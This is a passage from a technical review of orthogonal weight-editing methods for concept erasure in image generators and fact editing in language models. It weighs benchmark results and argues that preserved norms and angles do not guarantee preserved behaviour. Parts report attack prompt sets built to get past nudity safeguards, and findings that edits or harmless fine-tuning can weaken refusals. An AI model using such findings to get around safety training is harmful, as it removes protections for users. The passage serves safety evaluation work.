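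The results were closer on artistic styles. According to CLIP scores, ESD, which fine-tunes the model, erased Van Gogh and Monet more thoroughly than OCE, while OCE did slightly better on Picasso. But ESD changed unrelated pictures more. After erasing Van Gogh, its FID on COCO captions was 13.6, against 7.2 for OCE. These tests compute FID against pictures from the unedited model, so it measures how much the edit changed the model's output.

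The largest test erased 100 celebrities at once and checked 100 others.

| Method | Erased people recognized (%) | Retained people recognized (%) | Overall score | FID | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 3.44 | 94.42 | 95.48 | 18.33 | 4.3 |
| SPEED | 5.21 | 92.67 | 93.72 | 18.40 | 5.0 |
| MACE | 8.02 | 91.60 | 91.79 | 20.92 | 1,800 |
| UCE | 58.67 | 76.79 | 53.74 | 28.07 | 2.1 |
| RECE | 0.00 | 21.78 | 35.77 | 140.08 | 25.0 |

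Each accuracy comes from 500 pictures, so OCE's lead over SPEED is about nine pictures among the erased people and nine among the retained, which could be due to chance. OCE also led with 10 and 50 erased celebrities, which makes chance less likely, but these tests had many people in common. The retained celebrities were the ones on OCE's list of concepts to preserve, so the test doesn't measure the effect on celebrities that OCE was set neither to erase nor to preserve.

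Li and colleagues got quite different results from nearly the same test. They scored SPEED at 89.63, MACE at 87.06 and UCE at 34.60. In their experiment, UCE erased every target but left only 20.9% of the retained people recognizable, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiment it kept most of the retained people but failed to erase more than half of the targets. The two teams probably ran UCE with different weights on erasure and preservation, so its low scores may be due as much to the settings as to additive editing.

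### Attack prompts and a newer generator

People can also get erased content back without naming it. To test this, Sun and colleagues erased nudity and then tried three sets of prompts. I2P contains prompts that produce inappropriate pictures without necessarily asking for them, while MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell contain prompts designed to get past safeguards. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which an automatic detector still found sexual content. "Adversarial editing" means the extra rounds of search and erasure introduced with RECE.

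| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 52 | 63 | 98 | – |
| OCE | 11 | 12 | 5 | 38.31 |
| SPEED | 20 | 24 | 20 | 37.82 |
| OCE with adversarial editing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 39.73 |
| SPEED with adversarial editing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 39.51 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 0 | 0 | 57.22 |

(FID is higher here than in the celebrity test partly because Sun and colleagues used only 1,000 captions, and FID tends to rise when the sample is small.)

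Without the additional rounds, OCE resisted attacks much better than SPEED. With them, the two methods tied on both sets of designed attacks, and OCE remained better only on I2P. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the model against attacks, was slightly more robust than either but changed ordinary pictures much more.

OCE was less effective on FLUX.1 dev, a newer generator without separate cross-attention layers. Sun and colleagues followed UCE's code and edited some of the layers that process the text. After the OCE edit, Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 43% of the time, down from 93%. The rate was 56% with UCE and 44% with EraseFlow, a training-based method. On I2P, OCE reduced the rate from 44% to 23%, and EraseFlow reduced it to 21%. But OCE had the lowest FID, 26.3 compared with 30.4 for UCE. For objects, styles and celebrities on FLUX, the paper shows only sample pictures.

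### Rotation, objective and data

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with 100 celebrities using several versions of OCE. Comparing these with the additive methods gives a rough idea of what each part contributes.

| Version | Overall score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| UCE (additive) | 53.74 | 28.07 |
| Rotation with the plain objective | 91.70 | 20.79 |
| SPEED (additive) | 93.72 | 18.40 |
| Rotation with the subspace objective, no COCO statistics | 93.80 | 22.76 |
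| Full OCE | 95.48 | 18.33 |

The 38-point gap between UCE and rotation with the plain objective doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. The two methods optimize the same kind of objective, but UCE edits both the keys and the values, and it protects only the listed concepts, whereas rotation probably also used the COCO statistics. A fair control would add K₀ to UCE's second term, edit only W_k and tune the weights as carefully as Sun and colleagues tuned theirs. They report no such experiment. Two additive methods, MACE and SPEED, also scored higher than rotation with the plain objective.

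Changing to the subspace objective raised the score by 3.8 points, which is more than OCE's final lead over SPEED. This gain is hard to separate from rotation, because an additive editor couldn't use the same objective. The objective maximizes a distance that could grow without limit if R weren't constrained to be orthogonal. When Sun and colleagues also used subspaces for preservation, the score was 94.2, so most of the gain came from the erasing term.

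The COCO statistics account for another 1.7 points and most of the improvement in FID. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with a generic penalty on ‖RW − W‖², which treats all inputs alike, FID rose from 18.33 to 22.76. Using a third of the captions brought it down to 19.31. This benefit doesn't depend on rotation, since MACE already uses COCO statistics in its least-squares steps. It may also be somewhat inflated, because FID measures changes in pictures generated from COCO captions, the same kind of text that K₀ protects. Testing with a different set of captions would give a better idea of how other prompts fare.

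OCE's lead over SPEED also depends on OCE's settings. Sun and colleagues tried seven other combinations of the weights on erasure, COCO statistics and neighbouring concepts. Three scored below SPEED's 93.72, the lowest at 92.89. They also used a different erasure weight for 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. They don't mention tuning on a separate group of celebrities, and they ran SPEED with its default settings.

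### Later work and repeated erasure

No independent team appears to have tested OCE by October 2026. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) compares its method with two other closed-form editors, UCE and LOCOEDIT, but not with OCE. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) presents a projection-based method that, like OCE, takes a few seconds and works on FLUX, so a direct comparison should be easy to run. Sun and colleagues left CURE, a closely related method, out of their comparisons. Das Biswas, Roy and Roy describe CURE as editing the weights directly without training, but OCE's appendix classifies it as intervening during image generation.

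Results on other generators could differ too. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that closed-form edits that change the whole matrix frequently fail on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the model in OCE's main tests. OCE makes this kind of edit, but Sun and colleagues did not test it on Stable Diffusion XL.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) cites a benchmark with separate tests for three side effects of erasure: damage to neighbouring concepts, evasion through broader or narrower terms (a model that no longer draws a "car" might still draw a "taxi"), and leakage of the target's attributes onto other objects. OCE's tests on retained celebrities and object classes cover only the first.

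Erasing concepts one after another would be a particularly useful test, because requests to remove a person or an artist arrive over time. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 100 separate edits. They compared their own additive method, CEASE, with several other erasers, but not with OCE.

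| Method, after 100 successive edits | Erased people recognized (%) | Retained people recognized (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | – |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |

After editing with UCE or RECE, the model could no longer draw any of the tested celebrities. SPEED kept many of them recognizable but seriously damaged pictures of other things. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to two kinds of overlap between updates. Every edit has the same anchor, so each one slightly disturbs the outputs for prompts that resemble the anchor. The edits also push the outputs in similar directions, so the disturbances add up, much as they do when an editor changes thousands of facts in a language model. CEASE requires every update to leave the anchor's output unchanged. When past edits would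 interfere with the new one, it also removes the directions in which those edits pushed most strongly.

CEASE is additive, so its results are further evidence that addition itself doesn't cause the damage. Successive rotations can accumulate too. If OCE adopted CEASE's treatment of the anchor, it could no longer bring the target's output closer to the anchor's. A rotation that leaves the anchor's output fixed can't change the angle between the two outputs, so it can only move the target's output around the anchor's.

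## What preserved norms and angles do not guarantee

Rotating a weight matrix can ruin a network without changing the matrix's norm, its condition number or the angles between its columns. A network can also behave exactly as before when all of these have changed. Yet Xu and colleagues conclude from a constant norm and condition number that "the knowledge within the model is not disturbed", and Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about image generators from the angles between columns. Both use properties of one matrix as evidence about the behaviour of a whole network.

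### How far a rotation can move an output

Let z be a layer's output before an output-side rotation, so that its output afterwards is Rz. Every rotation splits the space into perpendicular planes and turns each plane by its own angle, leaving any remaining directions alone. (If R includes a reflection, it also reverses a direction, which counts as a turn of 180 degrees.) Turning a vector of length r by an angle φ moves its tip by 2 sin(φ/2) r. If z_i is the part of z in plane i and θ_i is the angle of that plane, Pythagoras' theorem gives

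‖Rz − z‖² = Σ 4 sin²(θ_i/2) ‖z_i‖²

Let θ be the largest of these angles. Then

‖Rz − z‖ ≤ 2 sin(θ/2) ‖z‖

If the largest rotation angle is 1 degree, no output moves by more than about 1.7% of its length. At 10 degrees the limit is about 17%, at 60 degrees it is the output's full length, and at 180 degrees it is twice the length. The rotation leaves the norm and condition number of W unchanged in every case.

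A random rotation comes fairly close to the upper limit. It sends z in a random direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to z. This makes z·Rz close to zero. Since ‖Rz − z‖² = 2‖z‖² − 2z·Rz, the output moves by about √2, or 1.41, times its length. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, like those in LLaMA3-8B, the figure is between 1.39 and 1.44 about 95% of the time.

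In their test with random orthogonal matrices, Xu and colleagues tracked only the norm and the condition number. The first multiplication would already have replaced nearly every output with an unrelated one, without changing either quantity. Running their four general tasks on the randomly rotated model would have shown whether these quantities are any indication of its abilities.

Bini and colleagues tested behaviour by applying randomly chosen transformations to Stable Diffusion and comparing the pictures as the transformations moved further from the identity. OFT's orthogonal matrices ruined the pictures once they were far enough from the identity, even though they preserved the singular values and, because OFT rotates the input side, the hyperspherical energy. ETHER+, which isn't orthogonal but can't move far from the identity, changed the pictures without ruining them. The evidence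 consists of sample pictures, and the OFT matrices moved much further from the identity than ETHER+ did, so the comparison shows that distance matters but doesn't show that orthogonality does harm.

The largest angle describes the worst case, which can be very different from the typical one. Averaged over random directions of z, the squared movement is

‖R − I‖² ‖z‖² / d

where ‖·‖ around a matrix is the Frobenius norm and d is the number of outputs. A Householder reflection has ‖R − I‖ = 2, so with 4,096 outputs it typically moves a random output by only about 3% of its length, even though it turns one direction by 180 degrees. Real outputs favour some directions over others, however, so an editor would need to measure the movement on outputs from actual text.

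### Small rotations that add up

When many edits rotate the same layer, their angles add up only if they all turn the same way. If each edit instead moves an output by an angle δ in a random direction, then after N edits the cosine of the angle between the output's first and last positions averages (cos δ)^N. After 90 turns of 1 degree each, the output would be about 9.5 degrees from where it began, compared with 90 degrees if every turn went the same way.

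Even random turns add up over a long series. If MOSE spread 4,000 edits evenly over LLaMA3-8B, each layer would receive 375. If each edit turned a layer's output by one degree in a random direction, the output would end up about 19 degrees from its starting direction. With all 4,000 edits in a single layer, it would end up about 57 degrees away, and the total change would be almost as long as the output itself. These figures are only illustrations, because the angles of real edits depend on the facts and on λ, the weight on preserved outputs.

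The preservation term limits how much each edit changes the outputs, but it doesn't necessarily prevent drift over many edits. If the editor measures each change against the outputs just before that edit, an output that has already moved by 10 degrees becomes the new reference, and no term favours returning it to its original value. An editor could avoid this by storing the original outputs, W₀K₀, and using them as targets at every step. The Procrustes formula would still apply, with A = [√λ WK₀, WK₁] and B = [√λ W₀K₀, V₁], where W₀ is the original matrix and W the current one.

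Xu and colleagues' comparison of final-layer vectors suggests that MOSE's later edits did not move its earlier ones far. But they used a t-SNE plot, which keeps neighbours close together in two dimensions without preserving distances or angles. Measuring the angle between each original output and its current version would be a more direct test.

### Three ways to change a cat

Sun and colleagues support their case for rotation with a small experiment on the key and value matrices in an image generator's cross-attention. They changed the weights in three ways and looked at the pictures for the word "cat":

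- Multiplying all the weights by 0.5 had almost no visible effect.
- Rotating all the columns together by a small angle clearly changed what the picture showed.
- Rotating each column separately made the pictures much worse overall.

They conclude that the columns' directions carry a concept's meaning, their lengths matter little, and the angles between the columns maintain picture quality.

The shared rotation shows that preserving geometry doesn't necessarily preserve behaviour. It kept the singular values, the column lengths and all the angles between columns, yet the model no longer drew a cat properly. This result supports the approach of Sun and colleagues, which depends on rotation being able to change a concept. But the same rotation also rotated the outputs for every other word, and the experiment doesn't show how the model handled those words afterwards.

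Halving the weights evidently did little harm for this word, but that doesn't show that lengths are unimportant in general. Halving the keys halves every attention score, which makes the attention weights more even. If two words score 4 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 98% and 2%, but with scores of 2 and 0 the weights are 88% and 12%. Halving the values then halves what the layer adds to the picture. If the multiplier were close to zero, the value vectors would almost vanish and the prompt could hardly influence the picture through these layers.

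The separate rotations change how the columns combine. A text vector c gives the output c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …, where w_i is the i-th column. If two columns are both (1, 0), the input (1, −1) gives zero because they cancel. Turning only the second column by 90 degrees makes the output (1, −1) instead. As Sun and colleagues argue, such changes could well spoil a picture, but so could any large rotation. They describe the shared rotation as small but don't say how large the separate ones are. An easy way to compare them fairly is to turn every column by the same angle, which changes W by the same Frobenius distance whether the columns turn together or separately.

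The experiment used one word and no numerical score, so it can't show how general the effects are. It also changed the key and value matrices together, so it can't show which of them caused the effects. OCE itself rotates only the keys. The experiment is a useful illustration, but a claim about concepts in general would need many prompts, matched angles and measurements on unrelated words.

### Later layers read particular directions

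A rotation can preserve the lengths of a layer's outputs and the angles between them and still change what the network does, because later layers are trained to respond to particular directions in those outputs. In attention, for example, the score q·k depends on the direction of the key k relative to the query q. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the keys for "cat" and "sofa" are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their scores are 2 and 0, so "cat" gets 88% of the attention. Rotating both keys clockwise by 90 degrees gives (0, −2) and (2, 0). Their lengths and the angle between them are unchanged, but the scores are now 0 and 2, so "sofa" gets 88% of the attention.

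Rotating the query along with the keys turns it into (0, −1) and restores the original scores. In general, applying the same rotation R to queries and keys leaves the scores unchanged, because (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k for any orthogonal R. Rotating only the queries or only the keys can completely change where the attention goes.

Rotation causes a similar problem in the feed-forward layers, because their outputs are added to the token's vector h, and rotating an output changes its angle with h. If h is (3, 0) and the layer adds (1, 0), the sum is (4, 0). Rotating the layer's output by 180 degrees makes the sum (2, 0). The output's length is unchanged, but the vector that later layers receive is half as long and contains a different mixture of h and the layer's output.

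Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show how much a vector's direction can matter. For each word, they calculated the vector that, when added at a given layer, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They subtracted one such vector from another in a language model, for example "dog" from "elephant", and used a Procrustes rotation to map the result into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They added the mapped vector to one half of a picture with the same object in both halves. Across several pairs of objects, the model reported the new object only in that half 92% of the time. When they fitted the rotation to shuffled pairs of words, the figure was 0%. The procedure rescales the added vectors to a set length, so the gap between 92% and 0% came from their direction.

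This also suggests a better measure of side effects than the norm. For a small change δ in a layer's output, the average change in a word's score is approximately proportional to v·δ, where v is Murphy and Brostow's vector for that word. After a rotation, δ = (R − I)z. Moving the output a short way along v can therefore change the word's score more than moving it a long way perpendicular to v.

### The same behaviour from different matrices

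Some changes to the weights leave a network's behaviour exactly as it was. They show that preserving norms and angles isn't necessary either.

The simplest example involves W_out, the matrix that fact editors usually change. In Llama models, the feed-forward layer has an additional matrix, W_u, whose outputs multiply the entries of the widened vector before W_out reads them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that multiplying any row of W_u by a positive number and dividing the matching column of W_out by the same number doesn't change the layer's output. Dividing all of W_u by 10 and multiplying all of W_out by 10 therefore raises the norm of W_out tenfold without changing the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues measured a rise of about this size after 10,000 MEMIT edits, but their model was badly damaged. In their account, the length of the vectors that the layer adds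 to the residual stream is what matters, and the norm of W_out measures it only indirectly.

Rescaling the columns by different amounts also changes the condition number. If W_out is diag(2, 1), multiplying its first column by 50 gives diag(100, 1) and raises the condition number from 2 to 100. Dividing the first row of W_u by 50 then keeps the network's output the same. In a larger matrix, such rescaling generally also changes the angles between the rows and the hyperspherical energy, which depends on them.

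Attention layers, which run several attention calculations called heads side by side, allow even more freedom. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix A and its key matrix by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves every attention score unchanged. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90 degrees apart. Tripling their first coordinates gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. If the first coordinate of every query is divided by three, each word still receives as much attention as before. So the angles between the columns of W_k, which OCE preserves, aren't essential to what the attention layer computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom between a head's value matrix and the matrix that maps its output back.

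These equivalences depend on the architecture. Many language models encode each token's position by rotating its query and key by angles that depend on that position. As *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, the only other rotations that then cancel are separate rotations within pairs of coordinates, though scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor still cancels. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, the non-linear function acts on each entry of the widened vector separately, so a general rotation of that vector doesn't cancel. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) therefore considers only reorderings of the entries in feed-forward layers, but allows rotations in attention.

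A rotation of the entire residual stream can cancel too. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to shrink language models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run them with 4-bit numbers. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the output side, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the input side:

W_out' = QW_out and W_in' = W_inQᵀ

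The stream now carries Qh instead of h, but W_in'(Qh) = W_in h, so the layers compute the same things as before. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each layer, which divides the token's vector by a measure of its length, and a rotation doesn't change this length. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes its component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an arbitrary rotation doesn't cancel with LayerNorm unless the developer first moves the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

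MOSE makes only part of this change. It replaces W_out with RW_out but doesn't adjust the matrices that take the result as input. Suppose an engineer puts the same matrix RW_out into two copies of a model and rotates everything else to match in only one of them. That copy behaves exactly like the original, while the other may produce nonsense. The edited matrix has the same norm, condition number and angles in both copies, so no measurement of that matrix alone can distinguish them.

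Murphy and Brostow's result on normalization implies that the angles between vectors in the residual stream are a real property of a model with RMSNorm. Without normalization, these angles would be arbitrary, because one could stretch the stream in some directions and adjust the later layers to compensate. With RMSNorm, the next layer's matrix can compensate for a change of coordinates only if that change is a rotation combined with uniform scaling, which preserves angles. Qiu and colleagues therefore had some reason to suspect that angles matter.

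But the result concerns the whole residual stream. The columns of W_out are vectors in it, as are the columns of every other matrix that writes to it. An output-side rotation of one W_out preserves only a small part of the geometry that normalization makes meaningful. It keeps the angles among that matrix's columns but changes their angles with the vectors that other layers write and the directions that later layers read.

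### Logical consequences, refusals and truthfulness

Even measuring the whole network's geometry wouldn't show whether an edited model is consistent, because the answers that should follow from an edit depend on what the facts mean, and norms and angles don't contain that information. For example, after an edit that makes Apple the developer of Chrome, the model should also list Chrome among Apple's products. But the question about Apple's products uses a different key, and the preservation term may require the output for that key to stay exactly as it was. Additive editors have the same problem.

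To define success, Xu and colleagues divide questions into those that should now produce the edited answer and those that should get the same answer as before. If an edit changes Chrome's developer to Apple, the question of who runs the company that developed Chrome fits neither group, since the right answer has changed but isn't "Apple".

Geometric measures can also miss changes in whether a model refuses harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites evidence that refusals depend on identifiable directions in a model's internal vectors and that fine-tuning can weaken them even when the training data are harmless. If a later layer triggers refusals based on an output's component along a direction u, then rotating an output from u to 60 degrees away halves that component without changing the output's length. A rotation could also increase the component and make the model refuse harmless requests.

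The training data may matter more than the form of the update. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests, some reworded so that the model tended to refuse them. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewordings and 88% of the strongest. Training it to answer requests it tended to refuse also made it more willing to help with harmful requests it had not seen. Training on the original wording barely changed its harmfulness score, from 1.01 to 1.00. The study didn't test rotations, but training an orthogonal update on the same answers would also push the model to comply.

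Bini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that check whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. On one of the test's two scores, the model got 25.2% before training, 27.4% after OFT and 28.8% after LoRA at rank 8. LoRA at rank 1, with a quarter of OFT's trained parameters, got 27.1%. The highest score, 29.4%, came from ETHER+, which isn't orthogonal. Orthogonality brought no clear advantage here, but the differences are small, and the test doesn't measure whether a model lies when it has a reason to.

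None of these experiments settles whether rotation protects safety training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) is about preserving safety during fine-tuning and cites earlier work on orthogonal updates. The matched comparison that would test for forgetting could also answer this question. Experimenters could train one copy of a model with a rotation and another with LoRA until both reach the same score on a new task. They could then compare the copies on refusals, truthfulness and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For fact editing, the comparison should also include questions about the logical consequences of each edit.

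### What rotation does protect

An output-side rotation can't lengthen the output for a given input, so any number of these rotations can't start the runaway growth that Gupta and colleagues found under MEMIT.

The bound on movement also has an advantage over a limit on the size of ΔW. Let W be diag(100, 1), which sends the input (0, 1) to (0, 1). Adding 1 to the top-right entry of W is an edit only 1% as large as the matrix, but it changes that output to (1, 1), a shift as long as the original output. An output-side rotation that moves vectors by 1% of their length changes the output only to about (−0.01, 1). The largest possible change relative to an output's length depends only on the angle for a rotation, but grows with W's condition number for an additive edit of a given size relative to W.

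This is the sound part of the argument about condition numbers, and it holds for every input. How much it helps in practice depends on how much the network relies on its weaker outputs, which add little to the token's vector.

The bound becomes less useful when the edit is large. If the new value lies 60 degrees from the old output, the rotation's largest angle must be at least 60 degrees, and the bound allows any other output to move by its full length. Other outputs stay close to where they were only if the rotation is selective. Suppose R turns a single plane by 60 degrees and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. An output then moves by the length of its projection onto that plane. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, this is typically about 2% of the output's length. The output for a closely related fact could move far more, because outputs for similar subjects tend to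 share directions.

### Constraints that would give a guarantee

With some additional requirements, preserving norms and angles would guarantee something about the network's behaviour, or at least about the edited layer. These requirements follow from the algebra above, and each has a drawback.

| Requirement | What it guarantees | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rz = z for every output z that a listed prompt produces at the layer | The network answers that prompt exactly as before | Covers only the listed prompts |
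| A limit on the largest angle of all the rotations combined | No output of the layer moves by more than 2 sin(θ/2) times its length | Rules out edits that need a larger turn |
| Ru = u for a direction u that later layers read | Every output keeps the same component along u | Does not protect behaviour that depends on other directions |
| A gap between the two highest-scoring answers that exceeds any change the rotation could cause | The model's top answer to that prompt stays the same | Requires a limit on how much later layers magnify a change |

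Only the guarantee for listed prompts covers everything the network does with them. If the edited layer returns the same vector for every token in a prompt, all the later layers receive the same inputs as before. But a ten-token prompt can use up ten dimensions, so about 400 such prompts could fill a 4,096-dimensional space and leave no rotation available except the identity.

Protecting a direction restricts the rotation less, because it fixes only one dimension. If Ru = u, then Rᵀu = u as well, so u·Rz = u·z for every output z. An editor who had identified a direction involved in refusals could therefore keep the layer's contribution along it exactly unchanged. The edit could still affect refusals indirectly, because later layers combine that direction with others in non-linear ways.

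A limit on the angle has to apply to the product of all the rotations so far, not to each edit separately. A limit of 10 degrees on the product would keep every output within about 17% of its length from its original position, after any number of edits. Once the product reached the limit, the editor would have to either refuse any edit that increased the angle or undo part of an earlier edit.
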